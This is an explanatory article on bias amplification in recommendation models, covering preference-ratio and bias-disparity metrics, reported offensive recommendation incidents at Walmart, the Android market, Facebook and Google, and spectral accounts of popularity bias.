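# Bias amplification in recommendation models and the experiments used to detect it

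## How recommendation models learn, and what it means to amplify a bias

A recommendation model scores items for a user and shows the ones that score highest. Streaming services use such models to suggest films, shops to suggest products, and job sites to suggest vacancies. Most learn from interaction data, the record of which users clicked, bought, watched or rated which items. This data is usually skewed. For example, men may have watched more war films than women, a few hits may account for most of the viewing, and some groups of users may barely appear. Bias amplification occurs when such a skew is larger in the recommendations than in the data the model learned from.

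### From a table of viewings to a list of films

A film service's interaction data, for example, form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. A cell holds a 1 if the user watched the film and is empty otherwise. A viewing is implicit feedback, from which the service infers interest; some services also collect explicit feedback, such as star ratings. Nearly all the cells are empty because each user has watched only a small fraction of the catalogue. The model predicts which empty cells would become 1s.

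Collaborative filtering recommends to a user what people with similar histories chose. It needs no information about plot, cast or genre. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2018) uses a simple nearest-neighbour version. To measure how similar two users are, it divides the number of films both have watched by the number at least one has watched. The users most similar to a given user are that user's nearest neighbours. To score a film the user hasn't seen, the method adds up the similarities of the neighbours who watched it and divides by the total similarity of all the neighbours. If a user's three nearest neighbours have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and last have seen *Memento*, the film scores (0.5 + 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.7.

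Larger services usually work with embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for users and items. Google's course page *Collaborative filtering* builds embeddings by hand for films. The first number runs from −1 for children's films to +1 for adult ones, and the second is negative for arthouse films and positive for blockbusters. Each user gets a pair of numbers on the same scales. The match score is the dot product, found by multiplying the user's number by the film's number on each scale and adding the results. For a user at (0.6, −0.8), who likes adult arthouse films, an adult arthouse film at (0.5, −0.7) scores 0.86 and an adult blockbuster at (0.5, 0.7) scores −0.26.

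In practice the model learns the scales itself. It starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the scores fit the table, which leaves users with similar tastes close together. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) describes a common form, matrix factorisation. The predicted rating is the dot product of the user's and film's embeddings, plus one number for the user (some people rate generously) and one for the film (some films please nearly everyone). Training reduces the average squared error over the recorded ratings. Each rating counts once in that average, so a group with few ratings has little effect on the result.

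Scoring every film for every visitor would be slow, so most services work in stages. Retrieval picks some hundreds of candidates with a fast model, and ranking orders them with a more precise one. According to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, retrieval on YouTube cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and ranking chooses about ten to show. A last step, re-ranking, can change the order, for instance to add variety. Some services use more stages. *UniRec* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou that narrows 8,000 candidates to 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and finally 6. The staged design has been standard for a decade, according to *TGR* (2026), but some services are now combining the stages into one model. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina (2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music in which a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and both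 ranking steps.

The funnel matters for bias because a film that retrieval drops can't be ranked, however well it would have scored. Places in the list are also scarce, and only one film can come first. A group's exposure is how often, or how high in the list, its items appear. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard way to weight positions, which assumes that attention falls by a constant factor from each place to the next. If 80% of viewers who look at one film go on to the next, the first place gets about seven times as much attention as the tenth.

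### Where the skew comes from

The simplest source of bias is unequal group size. If nine in ten of the film service's users are men, most of the viewing recorded in the table is by men, and the model will tend to predict men's choices more accurately. Yao and Huang call this population imbalance and give the example of a university that recommends courses. Women earned only 18% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010, so past ratings of computing courses come mostly from men, and a model trained on them may underestimate how much women would like those courses.

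Skew also arises when groups have unequal chances of being shown an item or of leaving a record of what they thought of it, which Yao and Huang call observation bias. A woman who is never recommended a computing course will probably never rate one, so the model has no data showing that she would have liked it. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that becomes the next training data. A missing interaction is therefore ambiguous. As *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) points out, the user may never have seen the item. Recorded interactions are distorted too, because people click items at the top of a list whether or not they suit them, and adjust their ratings towards other people's.

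Men and women also differ, on average, in which films they like. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, asked 630 people how much they liked each of 21 film genres. Respondents who liked action films a great deal had 5.4 times the odds of being male, compared with respondents who did not like them at all but had the same tastes otherwise. The figure was 4.9 for war films and 0.4 for romance, which means that romance enthusiasts were more likely to be women. The sample came through social media and almost half of it were students, so the exact figures may not apply to the general public, but the direction fits earlier research.

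It is harder to say whether those differences are simply taste. Roy and colleagues describe stereotypes about who should enjoy which films, and note that marketing and cultural expectation reinforce them. A man's viewing log would look the same whether he loves war films or watches them because advertisers and friends keep putting them in front of him. More careful record-keeping would not help. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of housing policies that kept Black Americans from buying homes in wealthier neighbourhoods. An entirely accurate survey of family wealth would still show the gap that resulted from this injustice.

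### How a model picks up a trait it never receives

A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as gender, race, religion or sexual orientation, that researchers use to compare groups. Keeping it out of the data fails as a precaution because other features, called proxies, still reveal it.

Suppose the film service never asks for anyone's gender, but the women who use it have, on average, watched more romances than the men. Training places users with similar histories near each other in the embedding space, so some region of it ends up containing mostly women. A new user who watches two romances is placed in that region, and the model recommends what the users near her watched, including films that have nothing to do with romance. Gender has then influenced her recommendations even though the service has no gender data to delete.

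In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how well a user's gender can be predicted from their embedding. They trained three collaborative filtering models on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, without using gender as an input. They then trained a separate classifier to predict gender from the embeddings of 80% of the users and tested it on the rest. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on men and its accuracy on women, so random guessing scores 0.5. The classifier reached 0.75 on two of the models and 0.70 on the third. Roy and colleagues report that earlier researchers had reached 80% accuracy using the ratings themselves.

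How much the embedding reveals about a user varies with the trait and the catalogue. On a set of music-listening records, Feng and colleagues' classifier scored 0.62 to 0.68 for gender but did no better than chance at sorting listeners into three age bands. A successful guess shows only that the embedding contains the information. Researchers have to measure the recommended lists to find out whether those for men and women differ more than their histories do.

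### Preference ratio and bias disparity

Tsintzou and colleagues supplied the measure that much of the later work uses. Sort users into groups, such as men and women, and items into categories, such as action and romance. The preference ratio of group *G* for category *C* is the share of the group's selections that fall in the category:

$$PR_S(G,C) = \frac{\text{selections by } G \text{ in } C}{\text{all selections by } G}$$

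The subscript *S* marks the data. The same calculation on the recommendations gives $PR_R(G,C)$. A high ratio can simply reflect a big category: if 70% of the films on offer are action films, someone who picks at random will spend 70% of their choices on action. Tsintzou and colleagues therefore divide the ratio by the category's share of the catalogue, which is $|C|/m$ for a category of $|C|$ items out of *m*, and call the result the bias, *B*. A bias of 1 means that the group picks from the category exactly as often as chance would. Bias disparity, *BD*, is the relative change in this quantity from data to recommendations. For any one group and category:

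$$BD = \frac{B_R}{B_S} - 1 = \frac{PR_R}{PR_S} - 1$$

The second form follows because both biases have the same divisor, so category size cancels out and does not affect the disparity. Category size still matters for judging whether a group favours a category.

Suppose the film service offers only action and romance films, and action films make up 70% of its male users' viewings. The model then fills 85% of their recommendations with action films.

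| Category | Share in the data | Share in the recommendations | Bias disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 70% | 85% | +21% |
| Romance | 30% | 15% | −50% |

The bias rises by 21% whether action makes up half the catalogue (from 1.4 to 1.7) or a fifth of it (from 3.5 to 4.25).

In *Crank up the volume* (2019), as in most of this literature, a positive disparity means that the model has amplified the preference for a category, and a negative disparity means that the model has dampened that preference. In *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, Mansoury and Burke (2019) describe the measure more broadly, as how much recommendations fail to reflect a group's preferences, and note that a model can even reverse those preferences.

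The disparity depends on the starting share as well as the size of the shift. The same shift of 15 percentage points gives +21% in one row of the table and −50% in the other. A category that starts at 70% of a group's viewing can reach at most +43%, while one that goes from 2% to 4% has a disparity of +100%. A positive disparity also does not necessarily mean that the recommendations are more lopsided than the data. If action makes up 30% of women's viewing and 40% of their recommendations, its disparity is +33%, although the recommendations are more evenly mixed than the viewing.

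The ratio also pools a whole group, so heavy viewers count for more in the data but not in the recommendations, where everyone gets a list of the same length. For example, if one member of a two-person group has watched 90 action films and the other has watched 10 romances, lists that match their tastes perfectly would reduce action from 90% of the group's selections to 50% of its recommendations. The disparity would be −44%, even though the model misjudged neither person's taste.

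### Four different faults

People call a recommendation model "biased" for several behaviors, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

A model repeats a skew when, for example, action titles make up 70% of men's choices in the data and 70% of their recommendations. Bias disparity is then zero, but the recommendations can still do harm, since a course recommender that repeats the past will keep steering women away from computing. A model amplifies the skew if the share of action titles rises to 85% in the recommendations, and controlled tests have shown that some models do this.

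A model serves a group worse when its predictions for that group are less accurate. Women might be recommended exactly the mix of genres they watch, but poor choices of film within each genre. Yao and Huang measure this by comparing prediction errors. For one of their metrics, value unfairness, they subtract each group's average rating of an item from the average prediction for that group, then take the difference between the two groups' results. Value unfairness is the average size of this difference over all items. If a model's predictions are half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men on every item, value unfairness is 1. Another of their metrics, absolute unfairness, ignores the direction of the errors, so it is 0 for the same model because the two groups' errors are equally large.

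Yao and Huang used these measures to test the sources of skew in a simulation of 400 students and 300 courses, where they knew every student's true preferences. Unequal group sizes and unequal chances of recording a rating each made predictions less fair, and having both was worst. The simulation shows that either kind of skew is enough to cause the problem, but because the students were artificial, it does not measure how large the problem is at any real university.

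An offensive pairing is a different fault from bias amplification. Suppose the film service lists a horror film about demonic possession as "similar to" a documentary about a religious minority. Each film may be unobjectionable, and the documentary's audience may well enjoy horror, but putting the two together is insulting. Ekstrand and colleagues would class this as a representational harm, which misrepresents people, rather than a distributional harm, in which some people get less of something useful. Wrong or missing labels can contribute. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a library catalogue that, as of 2020, could not accurately store non-binary authors' genders. Real services have shown users such offensive pairings. One bad pairing among ten million recommendations leaves every preference ratio unchanged, so a model can pass a test for amplification and still produce one.

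### When a difference between groups is a wrong

These measurements do not establish whether anyone has been wronged. Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for a moral or legal judgement of it. Tsintzou and colleagues note that people expect a clothes shop to recommend different things to men and women, but that the same pattern in job adverts is undesirable.

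Yao and Huang reject, as a general rule, removing the difference by requiring equal predicted ratings for every group. Preferences do vary with gender, race and age, and forcing the averages together can make the recommendations worse for everybody. Their objection is strong for films and clothes, where a recorded choice is decent evidence of what someone wants and a poor suggestion leads to a wasted evening or a returned parcel. It is much weaker for jobs and housing, where the record partly reflects what people were allowed or encouraged to try, and a missing recommendation can deprive someone of a salary or a home. The law makes a similar distinction. US estate agents used to steer minority buyers towards a limited set of neighbourhoods, which the Fair Housing Act forbids, and a property site whose model learned the same pattern from old sales could break the same rule.

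Many cases lie in between. Ekstrand and colleagues mention a shop that shows science toys to boys and not to girls. On any single visit this is a matter of taste, but over a childhood it becomes closer to the job advert. Even with films, a viewer who has watched a few action titles may get a list of "guy" movies that ignores his other tastes.

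## Reported cases of offensive recommendations

An offensive pairing usually becomes public because one user notices it and posts a screenshot. The screenshot makes it fairly certain what the user saw, and the company's response is on record, but the cause is harder to establish. Walmart eventually explained its pairing in detail, while outsiders could only guess at what went wrong in the Grindr and Facebook cases.

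### Walmart.com, 2006

In early January 2006, Walmart.com's page for a DVD set of the *Planet of the Apes* television series listed four "similar items", all about Black Americans. The items were about Martin Luther King, the actress Dorothy Dandridge, the boxer Jack Johnson and the singer Tina Turner. *Dirty Apes! (Wal-Mart, Dr. King, and the Planet of the Apes)*, a blog post published that week on Outside the Beltway, lists their titles.

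The blog Firedoglake drew attention to the page on the afternoon of 5 January, according to CorpWatch's *US: Wal-Mart Web Site Makes Racial Connections*, a reprinted news report. Walmart removed the links that evening and shut down its whole film recommendation system. Its spokeswoman, Mona Williams, said that the system was pairing titles more or less at random, and pointed out that it had also linked *Home Alone* and *The Powerpuff Girls* to African American-themed DVDs. The union UFCW (2006) published Williams's statement, demanded an independent investigation, and asked whether somebody had made the link as a racist joke. Bloggers suggested other explanations, such as shared keywords or customers who had bought both sets.

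Walmart gave a fuller explanation later that month in an Associated Press report carried by The Skanner (2006). Carter Cast, who ran the online shop, said that staff assigned films by hand to groups such as science fiction or African American culture, and software then linked the films in each group to one another. Before the Martin Luther King holiday in 2005, a manager bundled the King DVD with the other three films to promote it and filed the bundle under DVD boxed sets. That group had more than 260 other members, including a Hitchcock collection and *Doctor Zhivago*. *Planet of the Apes* was also a boxed set. Cast thought the links might have been up for a year.

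If Cast was right, the software had followed its rule exactly, so the pairings were not random and the bloggers' theories were wrong. However, Mail & Guardian's *Wal-Mart ‘heartsick’ after website glitch* (2006) mentions a surfing documentary that led shoppers to the same fantasy films as the King title, and a badly filed bundle of four films doesn't obviously explain that. Cast's account also comes from the company itself, but it is specific and not very flattering (he said "We should have caught it"), which makes it more believable than a vague reference to a glitch.

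### Grindr in the Android app market, 2011

On 13 April 2011 Mike Ananny was installing Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, on an Android phone. The first app in the market's list of "related" and "relevant" apps was Sex Offender Search, which shows registered sex offenders near the user. Ananny, then a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, described the discovery in *The Atlantic*, as Boing Boing's *Why does Android marketplace link apps for gay men* noted at the time. The full essay, which also appeared in Xtra Magazine as *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders*, contains no explanation from Google, which runs the market. Ananny considered four possible explanations without settling on one.

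A human curator might have thought Grindr and Sex Offender Search were related. The system might have matched their categories, "Social" and "Lifestyle" respectively, but both categories held many other apps it could have picked. It might have matched words in their descriptions, but the only word Ananny found in both was "sex", which also appeared in the description of an app about marine biology. Or many people might have installed both apps, which Ananny thought unlikely because the audiences were so different.

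Shared installs deserve more weight than Ananny gave them, because some systems don't need many to link two apps. These systems compare the number of people who have both apps with the number expected by chance. Suppose that a million people use the market, 1,000 of them have Grindr and 500 have Sex Offender Search. If the choices were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.5 (1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000), so five people with both would be ten times the chance level. A popular chat app with 300,000 users might share 400 of them with Grindr, but 300 would be expected by chance, so its ratio is only about 1.3. A system that ranked apps by this ratio would put Sex Offender Search far above the chat app, even though only five people had it and Grindr. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that Google used such a rule, but the apps' different audiences are not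 enough to rule out shared installs as the cause.

### Facebook's "Primates" prompt, 2021

In June 2020 the *Daily Mail* posted a Facebook video in which a white man called the police on Black men celebrating a birthday. More than a year later, Facebook asked people who watched it whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, heard about the prompt from a friend and posted a screenshot on 2 September 2021, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*.

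Facebook apologised the next day. It told AFP that it had switched off the entire topic recommendation feature to investigate the cause, as reported in *Facebook mistakenly labels black men ‘primates’* (2021). According to The Citizen, it also said that its AI was "not perfect", a statement that blames the model without explaining what it got wrong.

Most coverage assumed that image recognition software had mistaken the men for apes. This is the most likely explanation, partly because Google's software had made the same mistake six years earlier. But the screenshot shows only that Facebook had connected the video to a topic called "Primates". That connection could also have come from a text model processing racist comments under the video, or from viewing habits, if enough of the video's viewers also watched videos about monkeys.

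### Three routes to an offensive pairing

Learned co-occurrence, in which a system links things that the same people choose or search for, is the cause closest to collaborative filtering. In March 2006, customers who searched Amazon's bookshop for "abortion" saw the question "Did you mean adoption?" above their results. Battelle Media (2006) quotes a *New York Times* report that Amazon removed the question after a member of an abortion rights group complained. *Needles in the Haystack*, a chapter of *Blown to Bits*, reports that Amazon said the suggestion was automatic. The two words are similar, and many people who searched for one had also searched for the other. Jewish News' *Google removes ‘are Jews evil’ from search suggestions* reports that Google similarly attributed the autocomplete suggestion "are Jews evil" to what its users searched for. These were search suggestions rather than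 recommended products, but a shop that links products by purchase history can produce offensive recommendations in the same way.

Walmart's *Planet of the Apes* pairing came from a rule that matched items by their labels. The labels were accurate, since both products were boxed sets, but it was a mistake to use a packaging category to predict what a shopper might want to watch. If the Android market matched apps by category or keyword, the Grindr pairing arose in the same way.

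The third route is misclassified content, which is probably what caused Facebook's prompt. A model analyses the item itself, such as the frames of a video, and assigns it the wrong topic. If that topic is primates, a service that offers more videos on the same topic will offer videos about primates, even when the rest of the system works as intended. The clearest precedent, though not a recommendation, is from 2015, when Google's image recognition software labelled photographs of Black people as "gorillas". Google removed that label along with "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", and was still blocking the words more than two years later.

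A more recent case is harder to classify. At the BAFTA film awards on 22 February 2026, a campaigner with Tourette's syndrome involuntarily shouted the N-word while two Black actors were on stage. Google then sent some users a news alert about the incident that invited them to "see more on" the slur, spelled out in full. Landymore's *Google Apologizes for Sending the Worst Push Notification You Can Possibly Imagine* quotes the company's explanation that its systems had recognised a euphemism for the slur on several web pages and put the slur itself into the alert, and that its safety filters had failed to stop it. Google had arguably identified the topic correctly, since the article was about that word, but used the slur as the topic's name. Google said that no AI was involved, which is possible because a simple table of euphemisms and their meanings could produce the same result.

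The companies' repairs show why it matters how an offensive result arose. Amazon made "abortion" a special case in its search software, which fixed one pair of words without changing the underlying method. Deleting the gorilla label stopped the insult but also left the software unable to label gorillas. Cast said that Walmart might replace its hand-made groups with a system more like Amazon's, which used customers' purchases. That would have prevented another boxed-set mistake but exposed Walmart to any associations in its own customers' purchases.

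### Which of these are amplification

According to Cast, Walmart created the links without using purchase records, so it could have paired the films even if no *Planet of the Apes* customer had ever bought the King film. By that account, the pairing was not bias amplification, because there was no skew in purchases to amplify.

The Facebook prompt probably wasn't amplification either. If the model mislabeled Black people as primates more often than it did white people, it performed worse for one group, which is a separate fault. Showing this would require error rates for both groups, and these can't be calculated from a single screenshot. A skew in the model's training images might have caused such a gap, but Facebook didn't publish the information needed to check.

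A recommender that learns from co-occurrence can amplify a weak association. In the invented Grindr example, five of the app's 1,000 users (0.5%) had also installed Sex Offender Search. If the market listed Sex Offender Search first for everyone, every visitor to Grindr's page would see the two apps together. If the suggestion led more people to install both, a feedback loop would strengthen the association. Bias disparity would not capture this directly, because it is calculated over whole categories. Neither Google nor Amazon published the underlying counts, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened at either company.

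### Why averages can miss the harm

Walmart's software used the same rule to pair the King film with *Doctor Zhivago* and with *Planet of the Apes*. Unlike the first pairing, which is merely odd, the second is insulting because racists have long compared Black people to apes to deny that they are fully human. Facebook's prompt repeated the comparison. AFP noted that humans are primates too, but that does not excuse a prompt that appeared under a video of Black men and offered more videos like it.

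The Grindr pairing echoed an old slander that gay men are a danger to children, which, as Ananny notes, scientific studies have repeatedly rejected. He imagines a man unsure of his sexuality who sees the two apps together and decides not to install Grindr. He also imagines someone who downloads Sex Offender Search, sees Grindr listed beside it and takes this to confirm a prejudice. Ananny argues that people treat an app store as neutral, so they may read its suggestions as evidence about the world. The scenarios are plausible, but he had no data on how many people reacted either way.

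People may also encounter insults without searching for anything. In *If It Wasn't AI, Who Put the N-Word in Google's Push Alert?*, Courquet-Lesaulnier describes racist moments that happen during an errand or a meeting, and now arrive by phone notification.

The metrics that researchers usually compare across groups don't capture this history. Filing the King bundle under boxed sets linked four films to more than 260 products, creating over 1,000 links, only four of which led from *Planet of the Apes*. An exposure metric would have counted all of these links as extra visibility for films about Black Americans, and therefore scored the insulting mistake as a benefit to that group.

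Checking every pair by hand is not realistic. Walmart sold 25,000 DVD titles, which form about 312 million pairs. A company can search for known kinds of insult before release, but someone has to specify which combinations are insulting, because sales records do not contain that information.

### What incident reports can establish

A reliable report proves that a failure is possible. Walmart, Facebook and Google all confirmed theirs, which shows that large companies' systems can produce offensive recommendations. The evidence for the Grindr case is Ananny's own detailed account, which he published within days.

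Reports give too little information to calculate how often failures occur. The Walmart links may have been up for a year before a blogger noticed them. Groves learned of Facebook's prompt from one friend, and Facebook did not say how many other people had seen it. The number of people who received Google's alert was also unknown, according to TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for ‘Sinners’ News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026).

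The cases that reach the news are unusual, because someone has to recognise the insult, capture it and have an audience. Groves had worked at Facebook, and Ananny was a researcher who could write for a national magazine. Ordinary amplification is far less likely to be reported this way. A man whose recommendations are 85% action films cannot tell from the list that men's histories contained only 70%. Detecting the difference requires many users' recommendations and the data behind them.

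Fixing an offensive recommendation often removes the evidence of what caused it. By the evening of 5 January 2006, Walmart's *Planet of the Apes* page was recommending the sitcoms *Friends* and *Everybody Loves Raymond*. A reader of Outside the Beltway who followed the link found only *Friends*, and warned others against concluding that race had anything to do with the recommendations. When Facebook switched off its feature, it protected users but also prevented outsiders from trying the prompt on other videos.

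Later summaries can make an uncertain cause look settled. Eticas Foundation wrote that Ananny had deduced that an algorithm was probably at fault for the Grindr pairing, although his essay left open the possibility of a human curator. According to The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word*, the trade publication *Deadline* first called the Google alert AI-generated and then added Google's denial. But an incident database entry, OECD's *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology* (2026), describes the alert as AI-generated. A count of AI failures based on that database would therefore include a case in which Google says AI was not involved.

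In November 2026, *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described a journalist's attempt to reproduce offensive recommendations. Harrison Dupré searched from a new account for neutral terms such as "synagogue" and "rabbi", and within 20 minutes antisemitic conspiracy theories were appearing in the account's home feed. Harrison Dupré had not liked or followed anything, but had opened some of the hateful posts that came up in the searches and scrolled through accounts that shared them, so Instagram may have been responding to that activity rather than to the searches. Separating the two explanations would require a second new account that made the same searches and opened none of those posts.

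## Why a model can exaggerate the skew in its data

Incident reports rarely show how a model arrived at its recommendations, so researchers have also studied the problem mathematically. They work out what a simplified model must recommend given skewed data. In the simplest case, the model exaggerates the skew without making any mistake.

### A list only has room for the top scores

Suppose the film service shows a group of users equal numbers of action films and romances. They click on 6% of the action films and 4% of the romances, so 60% of their clicks go to action. A model that learns these rates exactly scores every action film at 6% and every romance at 4%. It then picks the ten highest-scoring films for each user, and all ten are action films. The group's preference ratio for action has risen from 60% to 100%, a bias disparity of +67%, although the predicted rates were correct.

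A list of ten action films also brings the most clicks, averaging 0.60, compared with 0.52 for six action films and four romances. Training a model to maximise clicks therefore doesn't reward preserving the mix, unless people tire of seeing ten action films in a row. A separate click rate for each film doesn't capture that effect.

The size of the effect depends on how well the model can tell users apart. If six in ten users in the group click on 10% of action films and never on a romance, and the other four do the reverse, the average click rates are still 6% for action and 4% for romance. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of user recommends ten action films to each action fan and ten romances to each romance fan, so 60% of the group's recommendations are action, as in the data. A model that knows only the averages recommends action films to everyone, and the romance fans get nothing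 they would click on. This is most likely to happen to new users, because the model has little except averages to go on.

Differences between films within a category matter too. Suppose that users click on 90 of the 100 romances at a rate of 3% and on the other ten at 13%, which still averages 4%, while every action film gets 6%. A model that learns each film's own rate will fill the list with the ten successful romances, and action's share will drop from 60% to zero. The list depends on the films with the highest click rates in each category, so it can exaggerate a small difference in averages or reverse it.

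### Accurate predictions do not guarantee a fair ranking

A proof by researchers at Google rests on a general form of the 6% and 4% example. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) consider pairs of candidate items in which the user clicked one and not the other. The model gets a pair right if it ranks the clicked item higher. They call a ranking fair if the model is equally likely to get a pair right whichever group the clicked item belongs to. The full definition compares only clicks that led to the same amount of later engagement, such as viewing time, so that clickbait doesn't count as a success.

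A model is calibrated if its predicted click rates match the observed ones, so users click on 6% of the films it scores at 6%. A model can be calibrated for both action and romance and still treat them unfairly. Beutel and colleagues prove this with an example in which the model scores each item at its group's average click rate, which makes it calibrated for each group. If action has the higher average, the model ranks the action film first in every mixed pair. That order is right whenever the user clicked the action film and wrong whenever the user clicked the romance. Pairs from the same group are tied, so a random order gets half of them right. If half of all pairs are mixed, overall accuracy is 75% for clicked action films and 25% for clicked romances.

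Comparing the size of prediction errors between groups can also miss an unfair ranking. If a model predicts a group's average click rate *p* for every item in that group, its mean squared error for the group is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.24 for both a group with a 60% click rate and one with a 40% click rate, yet the model ranks every item from the first group above every item from the second.

One counterexample disproves the guarantee that calibrated models rank fairly, but it can't show how often they rank unfairly. A model that predicted every click correctly would also be calibrated, and it would rank every pair correctly. Real models fall between these two cases, and only measurements such as Google's tests on live traffic can show where. The definition also applies only to the candidates the model receives. If retrieval has already removed most of the romances, the model can rank the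 remaining ones fairly while users still see very few.

### Popularity as the strongest pattern in the scores

So far the model's scores have been exactly right on average, but scores learned from a sparse table of viewings usually aren't. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* that these scores lean towards popular items for a reason visible in the table's structure.

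They use the singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into layers. Each layer has a weight for every user, a weight for every film and a number for its strength, called its singular value. The lists of weights are called singular vectors. Multiplying a user's weight, a film's weight and the singular value gives the layer's contribution to that user's score for that film. Adding up all the layers gives back the original table. The first, or leading, layer is the strongest, and it comes closer to the original table than any other single layer could.

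The following table, in which a 1 means that a user likes a film, needs only two layers.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four users | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of two other users | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The leading layer describes the four users and their two films, with a strength of √8, or about 2.83. The second layer describes the other two users and their films, with a strength of 2.

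Lin and colleagues trained matrix factorisation and two more complex models on data from MovieLens, the Chinese review site Douban and the Brazilian news site Globo, using three training objectives. In each case they split the predicted scores into layers and compared the item weights in the strongest layer with the number of interactions each item had. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, was always above 0.98. The strongest layer of these models' predictions is therefore close to a list of item popularity, scaled up or down for each user.

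Interaction data contain no negative numbers, so the leading layer's weights need not be negative either. Because this layer is a single pattern, it approximates everyone's viewing best when it puts most weight on the films that most people watched.

Popular items dominate the cosine, so even a very high value is weak evidence of how the leading layer treats obscure items. In the small table, the films' popularities are 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the leading layer's film weights are proportional to 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their cosine is 0.89, even though the layer gives films C and D no weight.

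### What the popularity theorem covers

Lin and colleagues also prove that the leading layer must resemble popularity under certain conditions. They assume that popularity follows a power law, meaning that the *g*-th most popular item has a number of interactions proportional to $g^{-\alpha}$. If α is 2, the second most popular item has a quarter as many interactions as the first, and the third has a ninth. They also assume that the model has enough capacity and minimises squared error, so that its strongest layers match those of the data. Writing $\mathbf{r}$ for the list of popularities and $\mathbf{q}_1$ for the leading layer's item weights, they show that for α above 2:

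$$\cos(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{q}_1) \ge \sqrt{\frac{2-\zeta(\alpha)}{\zeta(2\alpha)}}$$

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, $\zeta(\alpha) = 1 + 1/2^{\alpha} + 1/3^{\alpha} + \dots$. When α is 3, ζ(3) is about 1.202 and ζ(6) is about 1.017, so the cosine is at least 0.89. As α grows and the hits become more dominant, the bound approaches 1.

The proof is sound, but it covers data that hardly any service has. Under a power law with α above 2, the top item alone accounts for more than 60% of all interactions. The table records at most one interaction per user with each item, so the top item can't have more interactions than there are users. Users would therefore average fewer than 1.65 items each, whereas users in MovieLens 1M average more than 160.

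For less extreme data, Lin and colleagues use a more general bound that includes the strength of the leading layer. On MovieLens, the square of this strength is 560,000, more than 100 times the top film's 4,600 interactions, so they conclude that the cosine must be high. But with α at 2, for example, these figures would give a minimum cosine of about 117, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1. Such a power law therefore doesn't fit MovieLens. For real datasets, the evidence that the leading layer matches popularity is the measured cosine of 0.98, and the theorem adds little to it.

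Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, drops the power law, noting that pure power laws are rare in practice. One of the resulting bounds needs only three numbers. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the squared strengths of the first two layers, and let μ be the sum of the squared popularities divided by the number of users. If μ is greater than $s_2$, then:

$$\cos^2(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{q}_1) \ge \frac{s_1(\mu - s_2)}{\mu(s_1 - s_2)}$$

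In the small table, $s_1$ is 8, $s_2$ is 4 and μ is 40/6, or about 6.67. The bound on the squared cosine is 0.8, so the cosine is at least 0.89, which is exactly its true value. If μ is no larger than $s_2$, this formula gives no guarantee. Lyubinin also proves upper limits, so in some datasets popularity can't match the leading layer closely and must be spread over several layers. A service has to measure the match in its own data to know how far the spectral account applies.

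### How small embeddings and short training favour hits

The other layers can correct for a leading layer that matches popularity, so the match alone doesn't amount to amplification. Suppose the leading layer scores a hit at 0.30 and an obscure film at 0.10 for one user. The second layer reflects the user's taste, and it subtracts 0.15 from the hit's score and adds 0.15 to the obscure film's. The hit ranks higher with the leading layer alone, but adding the second layer puts the obscure film ahead by 0.25 to 0.15.

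The size of the embeddings limits the number of layers. If each user and film has an embedding of 50 numbers, the table of dot products can have at most 50 layers, even if matching the data would take more. Engineers keep embeddings small to save memory and to stop the model from fitting noise. When Lin and colleagues reduced the embedding size on MovieLens, the leading layer's share of the total squared strength rose, and popular films made up a larger share of the recommendations.

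Stopping training early has a similar effect, because the strong layers grow first. Lin and colleagues borrow a formula for this from earlier work on neural networks. For a layer with initial strength σ(0) and final strength *s*, the strength at time *t* is:

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/\sigma(0)}$$

The formula assumes that training proceeds in vanishingly small steps. If both layers of the small table start at a strength of 0.01, at time 1 the leading layer has reached 50% of its final strength and the second only 22%. Applying these percentages to the user above gives about 0.12 for the hit and 0.08 for the obscure film, so the hit ranks first, although full training would have put the obscure film first. On MovieLens, Lin and colleagues found that the preference for popular films was strongest at the start of training and then declined, but was still pronounced at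 the end. Removing more of it would have taken many more rounds of training, with a growing risk of fitting noise.

They prove a second theorem about how many users get the most popular item as their first recommendation. The guaranteed share of users rises as the leading layer grows relative to the others. This supports the direction of the effect, but the theorem is too weak to be a useful guide to its size. To guarantee that even half of MovieLens's 6,040 users get the most popular item first, the strengths of all the other layers would have to add up to less than about 1.3% of the leading layer's.

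The measured effect is large, however. On Douban, where Lin and colleagues used matrix factorisation, the recommendations almost eliminated the less popular items.

| Douban items | Share of interactions | Share of recommendations | Bias disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 20% | 86.3% | 99.7% | +16% |
| All the others | 13.7% | 0.3% | −98% |

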